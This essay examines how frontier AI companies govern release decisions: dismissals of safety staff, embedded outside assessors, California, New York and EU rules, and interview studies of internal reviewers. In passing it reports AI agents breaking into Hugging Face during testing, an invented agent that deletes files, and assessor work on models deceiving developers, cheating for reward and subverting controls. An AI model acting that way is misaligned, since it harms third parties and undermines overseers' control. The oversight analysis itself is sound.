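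OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic is right about internal models. A rule against public release would not have stopped the July break-in, because the agents were still in testing. It would also remove the release decision, which is when OpenAI's framework requires the most review.

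The sources were anonymous and included people outside the two companies, so the report doesn't establish how common each view is among staff. These employees thought their companies might be about to make a lawful decision that was badly wrong, but they weren't alleging that anyone had broken a policy. Neither company's formal channels include a clear procedure for hearing that objection.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause came six days after the Axios article. Staff pressure may have contributed, but the timing is weak evidence of that because Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. The decision is still significant because critics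 had doubted that Anthropic would ever hold back a model at real commercial cost. A pause on general release does not necessarily stop the company from training such models or using them internally, and its own spokesperson had just said that the responsibility starts there.

### Confidentiality and the cost of silence

OpenAI has good reasons to enforce confidentiality. An investigation of a break-in produces details that would help the next attacker, and an executive's inbox may contain private information about other employees. If people expect their messages to leak, they will write less down, and the directors will have less evidence to review. Safety researchers also can't be immune from dismissal just because their work is important.

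Companies also need to be able to end an argument. Under a "disagree and commit" rule, someone whose objection has been fairly heard and rejected shouldn't take it to every director, evaluator and journalist in turn.

But a dismissal also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Wang wrote that the message to those still at OpenAI was that they could be next, "without being told why". She has an obvious interest in saying so, but employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and their safest choice is to say less.

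A dismissal that discourages colleagues from reporting faults matters most when few people know about a fault. Suppose three people know about a fault in a model, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.7³, or about 34%. If a colleague's dismissal halves each person's chance to 15%, that rises to 0.85³, or about 61%. If 20 people know, the chance that nobody reports it is less than 0.1% before the dismissal and about 4% after it. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently. In practice, they may all wait for someone else to speak, which would make silence more likely in a large group too.

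The more tightly a company restricts information, the more it depends on each person who has it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have reasons to restrict more. In July Anthropic stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive its completely unredacted Risk Reports and set a minimum of 200 people instead, partly because the company was growing. That is still a large group, but a security investigation like the one at OpenAI might involve only a few people who understand the evidence, and OpenAI dismissed two of them.

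OpenAI could protect its secrets without frightening the rest of its staff. When it suspects a safety researcher of mishandling information, it could cut off their access at once and keep paying them while the SSC reviews the case. The committee would read the messages and the rules in force at the time, hear the researcher's answer, and decide within, say, 30 days whether the dismissal should go ahead. It could then tell staff which rule the researcher had broken without revealing the confidential material. OpenAI would pay a month's salary, and the committee would spend some time on the review. The SSC also has its own reason to want the review, because it relies on safety researchers for evidence.

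## Outside assessors and legal duties

OpenAI's SSC can also get evidence from people who don't work for the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies have since agreed to let assessors in, but neither has announced that an assessor can stop a model. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the companies' internal procedures into legal duties.

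### What the assessors can see

Anthropic's arrangement with METR started in October. Six METR employees have workspace in Anthropic's offices, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

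A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives each of them a narrower task:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
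| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its researchers work with OpenAI's, who are the main audience for the findings |

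Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, this rule may deter employees with doubts from contacting Apollo.

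OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse lightly.

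A narrow task can still produce a useful result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. One of the claims Apollo will test is that OpenAI's models haven't attempted to subvert their controls during internal use. A single clear counterexample would disprove it. An assessor who could attend every meeting but had no defined question might find nothing definite.

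Goodfire's role is harder to call independent. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined. Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and desks from OpenAI, but no other payment.

### What the assessors can publish

A year earlier, OpenAI had much tighter control over what outsiders wrote. Testers needed the company's written approval before publishing, according to contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The definition of confidential information included the contract's own terms.

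OpenAI's 2026 agreements with Apollo Research are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the arrangement.

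OpenAI can also request a delay before publication. Transluce faces a stricter limit and can't publish any results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The agents in the July break-in included an unreleased model, so this restriction covers some of the systems the public has most reason to ask about.

Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports in October, though it can still require redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the earlier terms, under which the company could have blocked the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing. Under the new terms, it heavily redacted METR's study of the pace of research, probably because the team behind that study saw far more of the company's data, while Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report.

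METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't tell which is right without seeing the evidence.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the complete report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material could help other developers move faster, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but didn't prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. His request seems fair, since Anthropic has already shown the evidence to one group of outsiders in confidence.

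### Influence without a veto

Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic, because it is too small, too close to the company socially and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and their employer can punish the bank.

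Assessors can still change what a company does. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to review the method. Their comments led OpenAI to change the final tests, though it kept the decision whether to publish. OpenAI recorded the recommendations it accepted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest.

Transluce can influence decisions more directly. It can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, or straight to the SSC. The SSC will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings on whether some of OpenAI's safety tests work. Because the SSC can halt a release, an assessor who persuades its members could in effect block one.

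However, Transluce's published terms don't require the SSC to wait for the report. The work begins in early December and takes six weeks, so OpenAI could release a model in the meantime. OpenAI could prevent this by requiring the SSC to answer an assessor's main findings in writing before approving the next major release.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers can require a company to have a procedure, to follow it, or to reach a safe decision. A company can meet the first two requirements and still release something dangerous, because its reviewers may honestly apply a bad standard.

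California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. It applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses one extensively internally, how it uses outside assessors, and what internal governance ensures that these processes are carried out. The law doesn't require a company to name a responsible executive, give anyone a veto or set up an independent committee.

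Suppose the invented company with the file-deleting agent were covered by SB 53, and its 3% limit applied to failures that could cause a catastrophe. It could lawfully release a model that failed in 2% of tests, but releasing one that failed in 4% would break the law even if nobody came to harm. The company could avoid this by first raising its limit to 5%. It would have to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days, but the law wouldn't require those reasons to be convincing.

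New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 went further than California's law, because it prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required companies to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced this approach with one modelled on California's, so the act now mainly requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeat violations.

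The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in specifying how companies organise themselves internally. Companies that sign must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. They must give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. They must also promote a "healthy risk culture", in which employees can challenge decisions about risk.

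The code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring a safe decision as well. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The signatory sets the criteria but must justify them to the EU's AI Office.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company name who is responsible? | No | The 2025 text required it, but the amended act follows California | It must assign responsibilities at every level |
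| Must it describe its internal governance? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs |
| How soon must it report a serious incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

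Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI signed it in 2025, as CIO Dive notes. A company that refuses must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance another way. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. A $1 million penalty in California might be less than such a company would lose from a one-day delay, so the publicity would probably hurt more. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which no assessor at OpenAI or Anthropic can do.

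The definition of an incident limits these duties too. In California, most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The July break-in at Hugging Face caused none of these, as far as is known. It might still count if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, if they did so outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the incident met these conditions, and therefore whether anyone had to report it.

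### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, such as measures to prevent it from deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

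OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with the ability to work on its own over long periods, and its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. California's attorney general, who alone can enforce these provisions, wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The complaint doesn't appear to have led to a penalty or public finding.

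Even without a ruling, the complaint shows how the law can make a voluntary document enforceable. When OpenAI wrote the disputed passage in April 2025, it risked only criticism for ignoring it. From January 2026, ignoring it could lead to a claim for up to $1 million. The attorney general wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous, only that OpenAI hadn't done what its framework required.

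The law also changes who finally decides what an ambiguous rule means. At OpenAI, the SAG decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, and at Anthropic the RSO interprets the policy, but a court could reject either interpretation. A company that wants to rely on a narrow reading should therefore record that reading and the reasons for it before the release.

Unfortunately, a company can also lower its legal risk by promising less. For instance, the framework OpenAI published for regulators in May leaves out the promise to halt development of a Critical model. California limits this tactic by requiring frameworks to address certain subjects and prohibiting materially misleading statements about compliance, but it sets no minimum level of safety. The SSC's power to halt a release is more secure because it comes from OpenAI's separate agreement with the attorney general.

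### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports the first deadlines: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

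The December deadline may change little at companies that already have safety teams. Anthropic describes the pledge as a partnership with external "auditors or evaluators", so it could argue that METR already meets the requirement. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has likewise presented its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. But auditing a company differs from testing a model. If an evaluator found that a model deceives its users, an auditor would check whether the right people had seen that result before they approved the release.

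The January standards could matter more, depending on how specific they are. Requiring every company to have a release committee would change almost nothing, since most of the signatories could already point to one. The standards would give the invented company's safety lead leverage before Thursday if they required the committee to record objections and let someone outside the product team hold a release until the committee answered them.

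Missing an accord deadline is not in itself illegal. But if a large developer writes the January standards into the framework it publishes under SB 53, it will have to comply with them, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty if it doesn't.

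## Studies of reviewers inside technology companies

Most of the disputes described so far became public because someone resigned, sued or leaked a document. To learn how reviews go when none of that happens, researchers interview reviewers, usually without naming them or their employers. The interviews cover many more companies than the news does, but they reveal little about the laboratories that build the most advanced models.

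### Late reviews and personal risk

The early studies describe reviewers who had little time and almost no authority. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All of them worked to make AI products fairer or less harmful, but 11 did so as volunteers, outside their official jobs. The organisations mostly acted only when the press or a regulator pushed them. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in a model being prepared for launch.

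Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Product teams often came to the ethics staff after training a model and shortly before launch, when any serious change would delay it. Reviews went better when a team asked for advice at the design stage. The ethics staff couldn't require changes, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This approach depended on personal relationships, which were disrupted by frequent reorganisations that gave one intern three bosses in three months.

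Interviewees described objecting as risky. One said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was dangerous because the process did not provide for such objections. Another had started a company's ethics work and then left, expecting to have to blow the whistle one day without any protection. Several thought people from marginalised groups faced the most pressure, citing Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

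Neither study counted how often objectors lost a promotion or a job. The samples also leave people out, perhaps especially those with the most serious disputes. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

### More staff, the same deadlines

Companies have since made this work more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the older studies, individual enthusiasts usually improvised the checks. Since 2023, researchers have found more dedicated jobs, internal audits and oversight committees. Some teams now look for bias while still defining the problem a model should solve, much earlier than the reviews Ali's interviewees described.

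More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Reviewers often have to fit into the product team's timetable, so they do a quicker check than they would like. Senior managers frequently resist advice that would cost money or delay a launch. Some reviewers burn out, and some of their colleagues choose better-funded work instead. Deng and colleagues want companies to build these checks into the launch process, because teams under pressure easily drop a separate review.

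This is the broadest evidence available, but most of it is what people told interviewers. Only two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments. Five of the nine people who reviewed this literature work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that met their own criteria for inclusion. Most of the research concerns older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, so the findings may not apply there.

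### Which boards can block a project

The most detailed comparison of review boards, *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024), dates from 2023 and draws on interviews with 17 people, eight of whom worked at organisations with a board that reviewed algorithms.

| Sector | Boards | How they decided |
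|---|---|---|
| Finance | 2 | Both needed a consensus to approve |
| Health | 4 | One by majority, one unanimously, one through its co-chairs, and one could only advise |
| Technology | 1 | Could only advise |
| Government | 1 | Could only advise |

Five boards could therefore stop a project, all of them in health or finance, where regulators had long required other kinds of checks. Approval could be almost instant for a low-risk model at one financial company, but could take more than a year at one health organisation if the software worked with patients' electronic records. The sample included only one technology company, too few to represent the industry, but the pattern is plausible because a bank or hospital can add AI to a review process that its staff already accept.

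Deng and colleagues also conclude that review boards are fairly rare and often lack clear authority, but they cite only two studies for this, one of which is Hadley's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined the published frameworks of 12 companies building frontier models and found that most don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups of practitioners recommended giving people at many levels of a company a veto that nobody could overrule. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about the subject, and they didn't have to estimate how many good products such a veto would stop.

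Companies can easily ignore advice from reviewers who have no veto. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That figure may overstate the problem, since it would include an auditor whose clients had followed 49 out of 50 recommendations.

AI agents may weaken even a clear veto. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that a person's formal approval doesn't guarantee that a person made the decision. A reviewer who signs dozens of an agent's recommendations each day may have stopped judging them. Anthropic is considering rules that would require human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which. The paper proposes that companies disclose any case in which an agent made a decision they had reserved for people.

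### Do policies change what product teams do?

The ethics staff in Ali's study thought that product managers held the real power, because they control a project's time and money. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product jobs in several countries. The interviewees, however, mostly described themselves as upholding standards their leaders had set. They did not think they had independent authority to decide whether a product was ethical enough to release.

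Some assumed that another team had already dealt with the problem. "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. At the company with the file-deleting agent, the safety lead could be waiting for the product lead to delay the launch while the product lead assumes the safety team has cleared it. The agent could then launch with the problem unresolved.

Pay and promotion also discourage people from stopping launches. One product manager complained that rewards were closely tied to shipping products, so anyone who stopped a launch without explaining how to fix the problem was also stopping someone's promotion.

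The survey is some of the best evidence on whether formal rules matter. People whose companies had leaders committed to responsible AI, written principles or a policy on generative AI were more likely to report each precaution that Smith and colleagues analysed. The largest effect was for adversarial testing. The odds of doing it were about 14 times as high among people whose companies had a policy on generative AI as among those whose companies had none of the supportive conditions in the survey.

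Multiplying the odds of adversarial testing by 14.4 raises its probability by a smaller factor. Suppose 3% of people at companies without such support do it (an invented figure). Their odds are 3 to 97, or about 0.031. Multiplying by 14.4 gives odds of about 0.45, or a probability of about 31%. The testing would then be about ten times as common at companies with such support, which is still a very large difference.

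A company that takes risks seriously may both write a policy and do the testing, so the policy may not be what causes the testing. About half of the respondents were product managers, only a fifth worked in information technology, and all of them reported on their own behaviour. The survey's list of precautions also left out delaying a launch, so its figures can't show whether a policy makes anyone more willing to delay one.

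No study described here compares the releases of similar companies with and without a veto. Boards also have trouble judging their own performance. Some in Hadley's study counted reviews, approvals or problems caught, but nobody could name a number that would count as success. Reviewers who prevent a failure have little to show for it, and one interviewee said that responsible AI staff were often among the first to be fired because they looked unproductive on measures designed for programmers.

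### Internal audit

An internal audit team checks whether a company follows its own procedures and whether those procedures work. It normally reports to the board of directors, so the managers it examines can't suppress its findings. In the invented company, auditors might ask whether the release committee saw the records of all four deletions or only a summary written by the product lead.

Banks and other heavily regulated businesses have long used internal audit teams, but frontier AI companies rarely promise to use them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of 12 companies a score of zero for involving internal auditors. These companies may have auditors whom their frameworks don't mention, but then outsiders can't tell what those auditors examine.

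*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out the choices a company would face, including which risks to cover, how often to review them, who should do the work and how much confidential information they should see. It also describes how audits can clash with release schedules, how few people have the technical knowledge, and how hard it is to preserve independence in a fast-moving company that its founders still run. Its arguments are about design, and it doesn't provide evidence that internal audits have made any AI company's releases safer.

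### How outsiders rate company governance

Two recent ratings try to compare companies on governance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, scores each company's framework on 65 criteria. A criterion scores 0% if the company never mentions it and 100% if the company's text is exemplary, and a firm promise earns more than a phrase such as "may consider". One researcher scored governance, two others checked the results, and the group then calculated weighted averages.

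The median company scored 20% on governance. A company that copied the best provision on each point from any of the frameworks would have scored 75%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting provisions that already exist. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, while Anthropic scored 75%, well ahead of every other company.

SaferAI based its criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Many of them also match practices that experts broadly supported in a 2023 survey led by Jonas Schuett, who also co-wrote the paper on ethics boards. Expert support is a reasonable basis for choosing criteria, but it doesn't show that the practices work at an AI company.

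The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, uses a wider range of evidence. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying largely on public material and a survey of the companies. Four indicators cover governance and accountability. Five companies appear in both ratings:

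| Company | SaferAI's score for risk governance, 2025 | Index grade for governance and accountability, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Meta | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− |

SaferAI and the index both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagree about the other companies. SaferAI read only the frameworks, and it marked Google DeepMind down for leaving itself so much discretion. The index's reviewers could also consider research, company disclosures and survey answers. xAI didn't return the survey, which may have hurt its grade.

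SaferAI's score for Anthropic applies to the May 2025 version of the company's policy, which was rewritten in February 2026. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance with 38%.

A larger problem is that a framework can describe a sensible procedure that staff ignore, or leave out a good one that they follow. SaferAI acknowledges this and says it checks whether a commitment exists, not whether the company has designed the process well. A company could therefore earn credit for a capability threshold set far too high.

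The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a summary of the same ratings, ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment, partly for its broader set of tests. Axios reported the grades on 7 July. Nine days later, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Reviewers who relied on public documents couldn't have known about the June advice that OpenAI didn't need to stop the evaluation.

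### Blocked decisions that stay private

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns products that a reviewer stopped and the public never heard about. Companies have little reason to announce them, and confidentiality agreements discourage staff from describing them. People inside a company can see more, but they need its permission to publish. For *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a company's AI governance officer studied a workshop with eight colleagues. The company checked the manuscript for confidential information but had no say over the findings. Researchers in this position are also studying people they work with, in a process they help to run.

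Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop a decision "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. They want companies to publish how many decisions were challenged, how many were changed and how many were stopped. These figures would be much more useful than the review totals that Google and Microsoft have released.

A count of refusals can be misleading. Two companies might each have 100 product ideas, ten of them unsafe, and each report two refusals. At one, teams expect a strict review and drop eight of the unsafe ideas before submitting them, and the board blocks the other two. At the other, teams submit everything, and a careless board blocks two unsafe products and approves the other eight.

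An independent auditor could tell them apart by re-examining a sample of the approved products. Teams could also help by keeping a short record of the ideas they dropped because they expected a refusal, since a reviewer's authority may have had the most effect and left the least evidence in those cases.
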